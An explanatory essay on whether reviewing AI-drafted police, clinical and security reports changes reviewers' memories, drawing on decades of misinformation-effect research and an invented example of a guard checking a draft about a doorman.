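# Whether AI-drafted summaries change the memories of the people who review them

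## What happens when a witness checks a machine-drafted account?

Doctors, police officers and security guards spend much of their working day writing down what has just happened, and several companies now sell software that writes the first draft for them. An ambient scribe records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Police tools such as Axon's Draft One turn the audio from a body-worn camera into a report. Trackforce's *ReportPro AI* turns a security guard's rough notes into an incident report. With all of these products, someone who was there reads the draft, corrects it and approves it. The reviewer is expected to use their memory of the event to catch the software's mistakes.

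This arrangement relies on the reviewer's memory staying the same while they read the draft. Psychologists call anything a witness learns about an event afterward, true or false, "post-event information," and that includes the draft. False post-event information can make later answers less accurate, which is known as the misinformation effect. So the reviewer might miss a mistake in the draft, and the mistake might also change what they remember, or at least what they say.

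### From the event to the signature

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how an ambient scribe turns a conversation into a note. A microphone picks up the sound in the room, and the device converts the signal into numbers by measuring it thousands of times a second. Speech-recognition software converts the numbers into the words that most plausibly fit them, and may also sort the words by speaker. A language model, a program that builds text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, then rewrites the transcript as a clinical note, following formatting instructions. Finally, the clinician reads the note.

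Each stage works only on the output of the stage before it, so the language model has no access to the consultation. Kuhn warns clinicians that "fluency is not evidence of fidelity". For example, if the software attributes a doctor's question to the patient, the model may write it up as something the patient reported, and the sentence will still read naturally.

Draft One works in much the same way. According to Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024), Axon gives the language model a full transcript of the recording and instructions for turning it into a police narrative. Murphy and O'Brien (2024) reported in *Cops are using AI to write reports* that the company also tried using software to summarise the pictures, but soon decided that the technology was not ready. Some other vendors' products also analyse the video, and others work from facts the officer types in or from a spoken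 interview, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer picks a recording, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length from about 200 to 800 words. The officer can also add details by speaking or typing before the software writes anything. The software then writes the narrative, by default in the first person ("I did this"), and may leave a bracketed gap for the officer to fill where the transcript lacked something the report needs. After editing, the officer types their name under a statement that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events" and that they would testify to it. Police departments can change this wording, but under the default, the officer vouches that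 the text matches their memory, and compares the two only after reading the text.

### What only the reviewer can supply

Draft One cannot include anything that nobody said aloud, as Axon tells its users. Ambient scribes likewise miss gestures, findings that the clinician saw but did not mention, and unspoken reasoning, according to Kuhn. Axon and Kuhn therefore both advise people to talk more while they work. But nobody narrates everything, especially during a scuffle, so the person who was there has to supply whatever went unspoken.

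Replaying the recording sometimes works well as a check. Draft One can show the video and transcript next to the text, and a video will settle many disputes about who stood where. But Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that what a video shows depends on the camera's angle, the light and when someone switched it on, while an officer also has touch, smell and a sense of whether a person was hostile or frightened. A supervisor who was not there can compare the report with whatever recording exists, but cannot add what the recording missed. Reviewers may also lack access to a recording. When a police department creates a new user role in Axon's system, the default setting lets people in that role read transcripts and use Draft One but not watch the video. Some ambient scribes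 process sound as it arrives and store no recording.

It may later be impossible to tell which words came from the software. Axon's setting for keeping the original draft is off by default, partly to let departments update their retention policies first.

Matt Gilmore, a police sergeant in Oklahoma City, told Murphy and O'Brien that a draft about his search for some suspects was "100% accurate". It also included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which he did not remember hearing. The draft may well have been right about the car. Officers often write reports hours after the event, between calls, and a correct reminder is one of the product's main attractions. But Gilmore could not confirm that detail from memory. If the speech recognition had turned "grey" into "green", he could have caught the error only by checking the recording.

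### The guard, the doorman and the sleeve

The example used from here on is invented. A security guard stands a few metres from the door of a club, wearing a camera that records sound. The doorman grabs the sleeve of a man trying to go in, and the man pushes past him. Somebody in the queue shouts "He shoved him!" and somebody else, talking to a friend about something unrelated, calls out "We're together!" Nobody mentions the sleeve. An hour later the guard opens a machine-written draft: "I saw two men approach the door. One of them shoved the doorman and went inside."

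The draft has three faults. "Shoved" is loaded wording, because it describes a real movement but suggests more force or hostility than the guard saw. The second man is an added detail. The missing sleeve is an omission, and it makes "shoved" more misleading because the man now seems to be attacking a doorman instead of pulling himself free.

Real drafts contain errors of this sort. The Federation of American Scientists memo quotes a prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, describing an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. In a Carnegie Mellon University research project, the input stated that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason. The software wrote that the victim had refused to go. A reader might miss this error because refusal is a natural way to complete the story.

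The guard has to do something different to catch each of the three faults. To reject the second man, she has to be confident that he wasn't there, and she may wonder whether she failed to notice him. She has no clear fact to dispute in "shoved", a word she might have used herself on another night. To catch the omission, she has to bring up the sleeve unprompted, because the draft leaves it out. Kuhn suspects that omissions are harder to spot than obviously wrong insertions. In one test of five ambient scribes on simulated consultations, omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors.

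People who write statements for witnesses also make such mistakes. In *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, a study of witness statements written up by police officers, thirteen statements contained information the interviewee had never mentioned. A witness who signs such a statement has the same problem as the guard.

### What the guard is checking with

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding (taking information in), storage (keeping it over time) and retrieval (getting at it when needed). Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, a teaching text by the psychologists McDermott and Roediger, stresses that encoding is selective. If the guard was watching the man's face, she may never have encoded the hand on the sleeve, and then she can't recall it however she reviews the draft. If she did encode it, she still has to retrieve it while reading a paragraph that omits it.

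Retrieval is also reconstructive, meaning that people rebuild an event from what they have stored and what they now believe happened. In a similar example from the textbook, a witness trying to tell the police who started a bar fight doesn't remember who pushed first, but does remember that one of the men had held a door open for them. That friendliness may bias the reconstruction in the man's favour without the witness knowing it. A draft that has already called one man the shover could also bias the reconstruction.

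A witness must also judge where a remembered detail came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) explain in *Monitoring what is real* that memories don't come labelled with their source, so people infer it from features such as how much they can picture or hear. If the guard pictured the second man vividly while reading, she may later believe she saw him. She might also make the opposite mistake and doubt an accurate memory of one man, because people sometimes doubt a memory that conflicts with someone else's account.

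*What People Believe about How Memory Works* reports a US survey in which 63% of respondents agreed that memory works like a video camera, recording events so that we can inspect them later. All 16 experts who answered the same question disagreed. To someone who believes memory works this way, asking a witness to check a draft sounds like comparing one recording with another.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

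Three things could go wrong when the guard reads the draft, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

**An error left in the record** is a mistake in the draft that survives into the approved text. For example, the guard might skim the draft at the end of her shift, barely take in the words "two men", and sign. When her manager asks about it the next day, she describes one man and a doorman holding his sleeve. The record is wrong, but her account and her memory are unaffected. The same is true if she notices the second man but doesn't bother to fix the error.

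**A changed report** is a later account by the witness that differs from the one she would have given had she never read the draft. Identifying one requires a comparison, because nobody can hear the account she would otherwise have given. A witness's report can change even when her memory doesn't. Suppose she corrects the draft by deleting the second man, softening "shoved" and adding the sleeve. A month later, a lawyer asks how many men there were. She still remembers one, but she also remembers that the software had put down two, supposes that the microphone must have picked up something she missed, and answers "possibly two".

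Research on memory conformity, in which one witness's report moves towards another's, gives reasons to expect such cases. *Blame Conformity* gives three explanations for a witness repeating somebody else's false detail: the witness wants the other person's acceptance, is unsure and wants to be correct, or has formed a false memory. Only the last involves a changed memory.

**A changed memory** is a change in what the witness can retrieve of the event itself. Suppose again that the guard corrects every error before signing. Weeks later, she remembers seeing two men at the door, although there was only one. If the lawyer asks how many there were, she may reread her accurate report first and answer "one". The written record and her answer are then both right, but her memory is wrong. Researchers can't observe this directly and have to infer it from what people report under carefully chosen conditions,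 which makes it by far the hardest of the three outcomes to prove.

The remedy depends on what went wrong. If only the record is wrong, asking the guard will fix it. If she is deferring to the software, it may help to tell her that it makes mistakes and to ask only for what she saw herself. If her memory has changed, she may still include the second man when she answers sincerely and carefully, and the truth will have to come from another source.

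One outcome can also lead to another. Police officers who testify months or years later typically rely on the reports they wrote at the time, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. A guard who signed her report without noticing the second man in it would read about him again while preparing for court.

### A check that may not be independent

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of AI as deliberate human activity meant to reduce risk, in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when necessary. Correcting a draft falls under what they call error detection. Whether it works depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions are effective. The guard can intervene by deleting a sentence, but it is doubtful that she can identify the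 error. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls this requirement "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it. It lists three other requirements: the power to intervene, self-control and the motivation to do the job properly.

The guard can't return to what she saw the way a radiologist who doubts an AI system's reading can return to the scan. Cameras may have been pointing away from the doorway, so she may have to judge the draft from memory, and reading it may be changing that memory. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, and a reviewer with an undisturbed memory would catch eight of them, leaving two. If reading the draft leads her to accept half of the errors she would otherwise have caught, six remain. The signed report also looks more trustworthy than the draft did, because a witness has vouched for it.

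Stanley argues that a recording and an officer's memory are separate sources, so agreement between them lends an account some support. If the report is a rewrite of the recording, and reading it changes the officer's memory, that memory is no longer independent of the recording. Stanley is more confident than the psychology warrants that later information changes the memory itself, which researchers have debated for decades. But even if the memory is unchanged, a witness who simply defers to the draft is no longer a second source.

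Some evidence already supports this worry. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) found that errors in an AI-generated police report impaired people's memory of the incident, though the participants had read about it rather than witnessed it.

So far, the law has concentrated on a related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of this bias. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, those rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. A warning about automation bias is useful to a guard who would otherwise skim and sign,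 but less obviously useful to one who reads every line and trusts her own memory over the software's text, if the text has already altered that memory.

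## Can wording met after an event change what people report?

It can, and psychologists have shown this in experiments since the 1970s. Most of the research has three stages. People see an event, usually in a film or slides. Then they read or hear something about it that contains false details. Finally, they answer questions about what they originally saw.

Researchers measure the effect by comparing answers about details on which people received false information with answers about control details, on which they received none. Suppose 30% of people get the colour of a car wrong after reading an account that doesn't mention the colour, and 45% get it wrong after reading an account that gives the wrong one. The misinformation effect is then 15 percentage points. The comparison matters because people misperceive and forget things even without false information. If the guard reports two men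 after reading her draft, she may have miscounted at the door. An experiment can show that false information makes a mistake more common, but not which people would have been right without it. It also measures only what people report, and whether the original memory survives is a separate dispute.

### A loaded verb

The guard's draft has the man "shoving" the doorman. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, tested how much a single verb can change what people report. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked after each one how fast the cars were going. Nine students were asked about the speed when the cars "smashed into each other", and four other groups of nine got the same question with a different verb. The average estimate was 40.8 mph with "smashed", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with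 "contacted". The real speed seemed to matter much less. Some films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students put a 20 mph crash at 37.7 mph and a 40 mph crash at 36.1.

Since people are so bad at judging speed, a student hesitating between 30 and 40 mph may simply have chosen the number that better suited the verb. Loftus and Palmer saw this problem, so in a second experiment they looked for an effect on something the question hadn't mentioned. They showed 150 students a film of a multiple-car accident, then asked 50 of them the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question and 50 nothing about speed. A week later, all the students answered ten more questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. The film contained none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those not asked about speed. The verb made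 a difference even among students who had given similar speeds. Of those who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group.

Saying that the cars "smashed" wasn't plainly false, since they did collide. But the word suggests a violent crash, and some of these students went on to report something that such a crash would have produced. Similarly, a guard who has read "shoved" might agree a month later that the doorman stumbled.

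That's an extrapolation from a small result, though. The glass finding rests on nine extra people saying yes, and 34 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group correctly said no. In a related study, *Integration of verbal and visual information*, Gentner and Loftus (1979) paired pictures with sentences whose verbs were more or less specific, such as "walking" and "hiking", and reported distortions in people's memory for the pictures. Still, a verb in a question about speed is quite different from a verb in a report that the witness is about to sign.

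### Objects and people that were never there

The second man in the draft is a simpler error, because he didn't exist. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) tested questions that presupposed things that weren't there. She showed 150 students a video of a car accident that had no barn in it, then asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn". The other half got the question without the barn. A week later, 17.3% of the students whose question had mentioned a barn said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the rest.

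Perhaps the word alone was enough, and some students dimly remembered a mention of a barn and supposed that there must have been one. To check, Loftus showed another 150 people a film in which a car hits a baby carriage. Some then answered questions that assumed the film showed things it didn't ("Did you see the children getting on the school bus?"). Others answered questions that only asked whether those things were there ("Did you see a school bus in the film?"). A week later, people claimed to have seen the missing items 29.2% of the time after questions that assumed them, 15.6% after questions that asked about them and 8.4% when the earlier questions hadn't mentioned them. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

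This is a concern for anyone reviewing a draft, because a draft is made of statements, not questions. The guard's draft also uses Loftus's technique. Its second sentence begins "One of them shoved the doorman", which presupposes that there were two men and draws attention to what one of them did.

In another experiment by Loftus, forty students watched a three-minute video of eight demonstrators disrupting a class, then answered a question about the leader of either the "four" or the "twelve" demonstrators. A week later, students who had read "four" remembered an average of 6.40 demonstrators, and those who had read "twelve" remembered 8.85. Only 10% of each group gave the exact number from the question, and when they were excluded, the averages still differed (6.67 and 8.50). So the false number seems to have shifted people's estimates towards it even when they didn't copy it. It's much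 easier to count one man at a door than eight people in a noisy classroom, so the effect on the guard would presumably be weaker.

### False details in a written account

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) ran the best-known experiment in this field, reported in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*. They showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half saw a stop sign at the junction and the rest saw a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned either the right sign or the wrong one. After a 20-minute break, they had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair. Of the students who had read about the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those who had read about the wrong sign, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

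Textbooks often quote those two numbers, but the gap between them exaggerates the harm of false information because the comparison group received true information. A second experiment, with 90 people, included a group whose question mentioned no sign. In that group, 19 of the 30 people chose correctly, compared with 13 of the 30 who had read about the wrong sign and 21 of the 30 who had read about the right one. A false detail therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while a true one raised it by about 7. The groups are small, but the gain matters because an accurate draft can improve a witness's report.

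All of these false details came in questions. Loftus and colleagues tested something closer to a draft. They showed 80 people slides of a man who walks into a parking lot and gets hit by a reversing car. Ten minutes later, the participants read a three-paragraph description, supposedly by someone who had had much more time to look at the slides. It got some details wrong, such as a shovel against a tree where the participant had seen a pair of skis. People picked the right slide 55.3% of the time for details the description got wrong, and 70.8% of the time for details it didn't mention.

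Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, used a longer account with more errors. They showed 180 students slides of a man stealing a woman's wallet. The students then read 15 sentences about the theft on a computer screen, believing that a graduate student had written them and that their job was to judge the writing. Half the students read a version that misdescribed seven details. They chose the wrong answer about those details 44% of the time, compared with 29% for students who read a neutral version.

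The effect varied a lot between details. The thief had only a moustache, but the misleading account added a light beard, and 33% of its readers got this wrong, compared with 7% of the others. Changing a tavern sign to a restaurant sign made no difference, with 41% wrong in both groups. When people had to say where they had come across each detail, the overall gap shrank to 30% against 23%.

The misleading account also added two things that had no counterpart in the slides: a display of shoes in a shop window and green vegetables in the victim's shopping bag. Among its readers, 24% said they had seen the shoes in the slides and 32% said they had seen the vegetables, compared with 8% for each among readers of the neutral account. These additions are a good match for the second man in the draft. Together with the barn and the school bus, they provide more evidence that this fault could change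 what people report than there is for the draft's other two faults.

Misled students were also more confident in their wrong answers. On a scale from 1 (certain) to 3 (guessing), their ratings for wrong answers averaged 1.52, compared with 1.95 for other students. A guard who came to remember a second man because the draft mentioned him might therefore describe him to a lawyer without hesitating.

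The guard was standing a few metres from the door, while most of these people were looking at slides. There is some evidence from live events too. *Memory Modification and the Role of the Media*, by Loftus and Banaji, describes a class project in which two students left a bag on a bench in a train station and a third pretended to steal something from it. The bag's owner came back and cried out that her tape recorder was missing. A week later, a student posing as an insurance agent telephoned the bystanders. About half said they had seen the tape recorder, and some gave its colour, although it had never existed. The project had no comparison group, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

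Misinformation can also change what people report about events they took part in. *The history of an idea*, a review of the field by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), describes a study of military personnel who went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation as part of their training. Some later received misinformation about what had been in the room or who had questioned them, and it affected their reports despite their training and the intensity of the experience.

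### Noticing that something is wrong

Some people in every experiment resist the false details. The leading explanation is discrepancy detection, which means noticing that an account differs from what one remembers. On this view, people who notice the conflict while reading can reject the false detail, and those who don't may add it to their memory of the event. A reviewer's job is to detect discrepancies, so it matters how well people can do this.

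Tousignant and colleagues showed 120 students slides of the wallet theft, followed by an account with a single error, which gave the victim's friend black hair instead of red. Immediately afterwards, an experimenter asked each student whether they had noticed any differences between the two. Among the slower half of the readers, 12% mentioned the hair, compared with one of the 60 faster readers. Slow readers might just be more careful people, so the researchers told another 90 students how fast to read. Of those told to read slowly, 11% mentioned the hair, while nobody told to hurry did. In a final experiment, telling people to read slowly also made them more resistant to the misinformation.

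So reading slowly helps, but even the slow readers mostly missed the error or didn't mention it, and forgetting can't explain all of those cases. In the earlier experiment, 74% of the students whose account didn't give the friend's hair colour chose the right colour from two options. Allowing for lucky guesses, about half of them probably remembered it. Many of the people who read "black hair" must therefore have remembered the right colour and still not reported the error.

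The participants thought they were judging prose style, and nobody had told them to look for mistakes. But the guard knows that the draft may contain mistakes and that she is responsible for catching them. She ought to do better than 12%, though these experiments don't show how much better.

Where an error sits in a sentence also affects whether people later report it. Tousignant and colleagues cite an earlier study by Loftus in which people saw an intruder with no moustache. More of them later claimed to have seen a moustache if a question about whether the intruder said anything had mentioned it in passing than if the question had asked about the moustache's colour. People are more likely to scrutinise a false detail when it is the focus of the sentence. This is another reason to worry about "one of them", which mentions the extra man only in passing.

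One glaring mistake may not put people on their guard against other mistakes. Loftus reported in 1979 that it did, and that people weren't taken in by the glaring mistake itself. O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, tried to replicate both findings in two large experiments and mostly failed. If the guard's draft had put the club in the wrong city, she might well have corrected the city and still accepted the second man.

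### Delay, attention and tiredness

As a memory fades, a reader has less to compare the draft with. In their largest experiment, with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues varied when students read about the wrong traffic sign and tested them up to a week after the slides. Of the students who read the false detail straight after the slides, 46% later chose the right sign, compared with 31.5% of those who read it just before the test. Students who read it late were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

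Misinformation may do more damage when it comes late because it meets a weaker memory, or because it is fresher when the test begins. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers admitted that a better design would have independently varied the delay before the misinformation and the delay between it and the test, but this would have needed nearly three times as many students. They also pointed to a contrary result by Dooling and Christiaansen, who used quite different material and found that early misinformation did more damage. Nobody could explain the conflict. Tousignant and colleagues found that a 20-minute gap made no difference to people's accuracy.

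For the guard, an hour's delay before reading the draft may therefore matter little. The risk is probably greater months later, when she rereads the signed report on the morning of a hearing. Her memory of the event will be weak by then and she will have just read the report, so both possible reasons apply. She will also be reading it for at least the second time, and repetition increases the risk. In an experiment on a filmed burglary, described in the 2025 review by Loftus and colleagues, people exposed to a false suggestion three times accepted it more often than people exposed to it once.

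Attention during the event also matters, because a witness who never took in a detail can't notice that later wording contradicts it. Loftus and colleagues call the traffic sign a peripheral detail, and when they asked 90 people to fill in a sketch of the scene, only 45% included the correct sign. More people did so when the sketch already had a car near the junction to draw their attention there.

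Memories of the central facts of an event may be much harder to change, but the founding experiments provide little evidence either way because they concentrated on things like signs, hair and shop windows. The number of men trying to get in is surely more central to a guard whose job is to watch the door than a traffic sign is to a student watching slides. That is the main reason for caution in applying the results to the second man.

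Sleep loss may matter too. In one study in the 2025 review, people who had gone without sleep when they saw a crime were more likely to form false memories after misinformation. Sleep loss that began after the event and ended before the misinformation did not have a comparable effect.

### How well the findings have held up

Misleading information met after an event can change what people report, and this finding is about as well established as any in the psychology of memory. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis, statistically pools 480 studies published between 1975 and 2025, with 59,079 participants. The average effect was 0.735 standard deviations, which means a typical misled person did worse than roughly three-quarters of the people who had received no misinformation.

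But the results varied widely. The effects in the meta-analysis had a variance of 0.697, or a standard deviation of about 0.83. That's larger than the average effect, so some combinations of event, account and test presumably produce no effect or even the reverse. The meta-analysis suggests treating the misinformation effect as a family of related phenomena. The average is therefore not a sound estimate of the effect on guards reading drafts.

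They found a larger effect where the control group was more accurate, although fading memories are supposed to make people more vulnerable. A likely explanation is that people who have completely forgotten the sign are already guessing, so their accuracy can't fall much further. If so, an incorrect draft would reduce accuracy most among witnesses who remember well enough to answer correctly on their own but not well enough to object to the draft.

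Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the traffic-sign experiment online, using a car accident created in the video game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often. The team, which included Loftus, then changed the test to offer four options and let people bet points on their answers, to discourage them from giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The effect was smaller but still present.

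### What an account leaves out

The draft's remaining fault is that it leaves out the sleeve. Most of the research on misinformation does not apply to this omission, because it contains no false detail for the guard to accept or reject.

An omission at least deprives her of a reminder. In one of her 1975 experiments, Loftus showed 150 students a film in which a car runs a stop sign. Half then answered a question that mentioned the sign, and the other half answered one that mentioned the car's right turn instead. A few minutes later, 53% of the students who had read about the sign said they had seen it, compared with 35% of the others. The guard's draft reminds her of the push but not of the hand on the sleeve, which could make her account lopsided even if the draft did not harm her memory of the sleeve.

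It's harder to say whether an omission leaves people worse off than if they had read nothing. Wright, Loftus and Hall (2001), in *Now You See It; Now You Don't*, found that leaving a scene out of a later account could make people less likely to recall or recognise it. In *Silence Is Not Golden* (Cuc, Koppel and Hirst, 2007), one person recounted part of the material that two people had learned, while the other listened. The listeners later had more trouble remembering things the speaker had skipped if those things were closely related to what the speaker had mentioned. The proposed explanation is that listeners silently remember along with the speaker, and that recalling some details makes closely related ones harder to recall.

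If the same thing happens when people read, a draft that describes the man's push might make the doorman's grab at the sleeve especially hard to recall, because the two acts involved the same people and took place within a second or two. But the listeners in the 2007 experiments weren't checking an account of a fight they had seen, and a reader who pauses to picture the scene for herself may remember it better.

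The large traffic-sign experiment by Loftus and colleagues offers a hint of such a benefit. Some students answered questions that never mentioned a sign. At delays of 20 minutes and a day, those who answered them right after the slides scored about 15 percentage points higher on the sign than those who answered them just before the test. The researchers thought that answering early might have led people to review the whole incident and refresh their memory of details the questions hadn't covered. The difference wasn't statistically significant across all the delays, and answering questions takes more effort than reading a paragraph.

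The evidence on the sleeve is therefore thin and mixed. This is a problem because omissions far outnumbered other errors in the test of ambient scribes on simulated consultations.

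## Is the memory changed, or only the answer?

People give more wrong answers after reading a false account, but they can do so even if their original memory is intact. A guard who saw one man come to the door might tell a lawyer there were two after reviewing an AI draft that described two. She may have lost her memory of the one man, or she may still have it and be repeating the draft. If she still has it, the lawyer might be able to help her recall it.

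Loftus and colleagues took their traffic-sign results to mean that the false sign had altered people's memory of the true one, and most researchers agreed until the mid-1980s. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza then argued that the experiments gave no evidence of harm to anyone's memory. The dispute lasted over a decade and was mostly about experiments in which people saw one tool, such as a hammer, and later read that it was another, such as a screwdriver.

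### Different routes to the same wrong answer

Loftus and Hoffman (1989), in *Misinformation and Memory*, imagine a customer who sees a robber take a hammer, hears another customer mention a screwdriver, and later tells the police that the robber took a screwdriver. They point out that four customers could give that answer for four different reasons. The guard could arrive at "two men" in at least five ways.

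The most drastic explanation is overwriting, in which she stored a memory of one man, then read about two, and the new number replaced the old one. Under blocking, both numbers are still in her memory, but the newer one makes the older one harder to recall. Psychologists call both memory impairment, because reading the draft has made her worse at remembering what she saw.

She could also answer "two" without any such harm. She may never have noticed how many men there were, or may have forgotten before she opened the draft, and taken the number from it. She may still remember seeing one man, but also remember that the draft said two and defer to it. Or she may remember the second man from the draft but believe she saw him, which is source confusion.

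Source confusion overlaps with the other explanations. A customer who never noticed the hammer can come to believe he saw a screwdriver, in which case he had no original memory to impair. But as Loftus and Hoffman note, a customer who did store the hammer can make the same mistake and also forget the hammer. Deference, by contrast, changes only what a witness reports. If the guard sincerely remembers seeing a second man, her memory has changed, whether or not an accurate memory survives alongside the false one.

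### How scores can fall with no memory lost

In *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) showed that the usual experiment could produce a misinformation effect even if the false details harmed nobody's memory. Their argument depends on the final test, in which people choose between the original detail and the false one.

Let r be the share of people who remember the original detail. Let m be the share of the others who remember the false detail and choose it. Everyone else guesses and is right half the time. The expected scores are then:

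- Controls: r + (1 − r)/2
- Misled people: r + (1 − r)(1 − m)/2

Suppose r is 0.4 and m is 0.5, with 100 people in each group. In the control group, 40 people remember the hammer and the other 60 guess, 30 of them correctly, so the group scores 70%. In the misled group, 40 people also remember the hammer. Of the 60 who don't, 30 remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it, and the other 30 guess, 15 of them correctly. The misled group therefore scores 55%, which is 15 points lower, even though just as many of its members remember the hammer.

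This reasoning fits some of the founding results well. In the traffic-sign experiment, 19 of the 30 controls chose correctly, compared with 13 of the 30 misled people. Suppose that 8 people in each group remembered the sign. If the other 22 controls guessed, about 11 would be right, making 19. If 12 of the other 22 misled people picked the wrong sign because they had read about it and 10 guessed, about 5 would be right, making 13. Nobody measured those shares, so this doesn't prove that everyone's memory was intact, but the misled group could have scored lower even if it was, so the lower score doesn't prove that anyone's memory changed.

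The formula also leaves out deference. Some people may remember both tools but choose the screwdriver because they trust the written account or think the experimenter wants that answer. That would widen the gap further, again without any memory loss.

### A test without the false detail

McCloskey and Zaragoza solved this problem by leaving the false detail out of the answer choices. They showed people slides of a maintenance man repairing a chair in an office. Someone who saw a hammer in the slides might then read an account that mentioned a screwdriver instead. On what became known as the modified test, that person chose between the hammer and a wrench, which had appeared in neither the slides nor the account.

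Remembering the screwdriver no longer helps or hurts people's scores. People who have forgotten the hammer must guess, whether or not they were misled. If reading about the screwdriver leaves memory of the hammer intact, both groups should therefore score r + (1 − r)/2, or 70% in the example above. If it damages that memory, fewer misled people will remember the hammer and their score will be lower.

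In six experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference between the controls, who scored about 75% on average, and the misled groups, who scored about 72%. In two experiments, the misled people did slightly better. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that there was no evidence that misleading information impairs memory for the original event.

*A theoretical review of the misinformation effect* (Ayers and Reder, 1998) describes a later study in which Zaragoza and two colleagues got a similar result by asking people to recall the detail instead of choosing it. People who had seen a soft drink can might read that it was a can of Planters peanuts. The researchers then asked which brand of soft drink they had seen, so "Planters" could not be an answer. Misled people recalled the brand as well as controls did, both when the task was hard (about 30% correct) and when it was easier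 (about 60%).

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, accepted that the no-impairment hypothesis was plausible, but argued that the modified test might not be good enough to settle the question. One problem is that about half of the people who lose the memory will still guess correctly. Take the 100 misled people from before, 40 of whom would have remembered the hammer, and suppose that reading about the screwdriver erased a fifth of those memories. Now 32 people remember and 68 guess, 34 of them correctly, for a total of 66%. An experiment of ordinary size could easily miss a drop of only four points from 70%.

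The test may also be poor at detecting blocking. If the screwdriver isn't one of the choices, someone whose first thought is "screwdriver" has to keep searching and may eventually reach the hammer. In a 1989 experiment by Loftus and three colleagues, misled people took longer than controls to pick the original on the modified test, as one would expect if some of them had to search harder.

This limits what the modified test can tell us about a reviewer, because the test excludes the draft's mistake as a possible answer. When a lawyer asks the guard how many men there were, the guard can still give the draft's mistaken answer, "two".

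### Small losses, added together

Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, collected 48 comparisons that used the modified test, from 13 articles and chapters. They set aside four in which nearly everybody answered correctly. Only 14 of the remaining 44 had shown a significant effect on their own. Across all 44, however, misled people averaged 71.7% correct and controls 75.8%, a difference too consistent to put down to chance. The misled group did worse in 30 comparisons, better in 10 and the same in four.

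If people either remember a detail or guess, the 4.1-point gap in scores reflects a difference in memory about twice as large. A score of 75.8% would mean that about 52% of the controls remembered the detail, and a score of 71.7% would mean that about 43% of the misled people did. By this estimate, about one in six of the misled people who would otherwise have remembered the detail had lost the memory or couldn't retrieve it.

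Payne and colleagues also found larger effects where the controls had scored higher, as the meta-analysis of fifty years of research later did. Control scores averaged 81.1% in the experiments with significant effects and 73.6% in the others, which may help explain why McCloskey and Zaragoza found so little. Payne and colleagues considered whether chance alone could have produced the pattern. Chance should have produced about as many large effects in the opposite direction, but there were very few. They admitted that researchers might not have published such odd results.

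Other psychologists changed the test differently, asking about one tool at a time. Robert Belli asked some people whether they had seen a hammer and others whether they had seen a wrench. Misled people were less likely than controls to say yes to the hammer, which they had seen. This result could also occur without the misinformation changing anyone's memory of the hammer. Someone who has forgotten the hammer but remembers a screwdriver will say no to "hammer", where a control might guess yes. That person should also be unusually good at rejecting the wrench, as Belli's misled participants were.

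But Belli estimated that this didn't account for everything. According to Loftus and Hoffman, he estimated that 32.6% of correct answers came from a real memory of the original among controls, compared with 26% among misled people. That is a drop of about a fifth, close to the one in six implied by the pooled results from the modified test.

Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, asked each person about all three tools. Misled people said yes to the false tool more often than to the real one, and they were highly confident when they did. Loftus and two colleagues had also found that misled people picked the false detail faster than any other group picked any answer. Loftus and Hoffman took the speed and confidence as evidence that few of these people were guessing. Both are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people weighed two conflicting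 memories and decided to trust the text. But they are only weak evidence against gap-filling, because somebody who never noticed the hammer and clearly remembers a screwdriver has no reason to hesitate.

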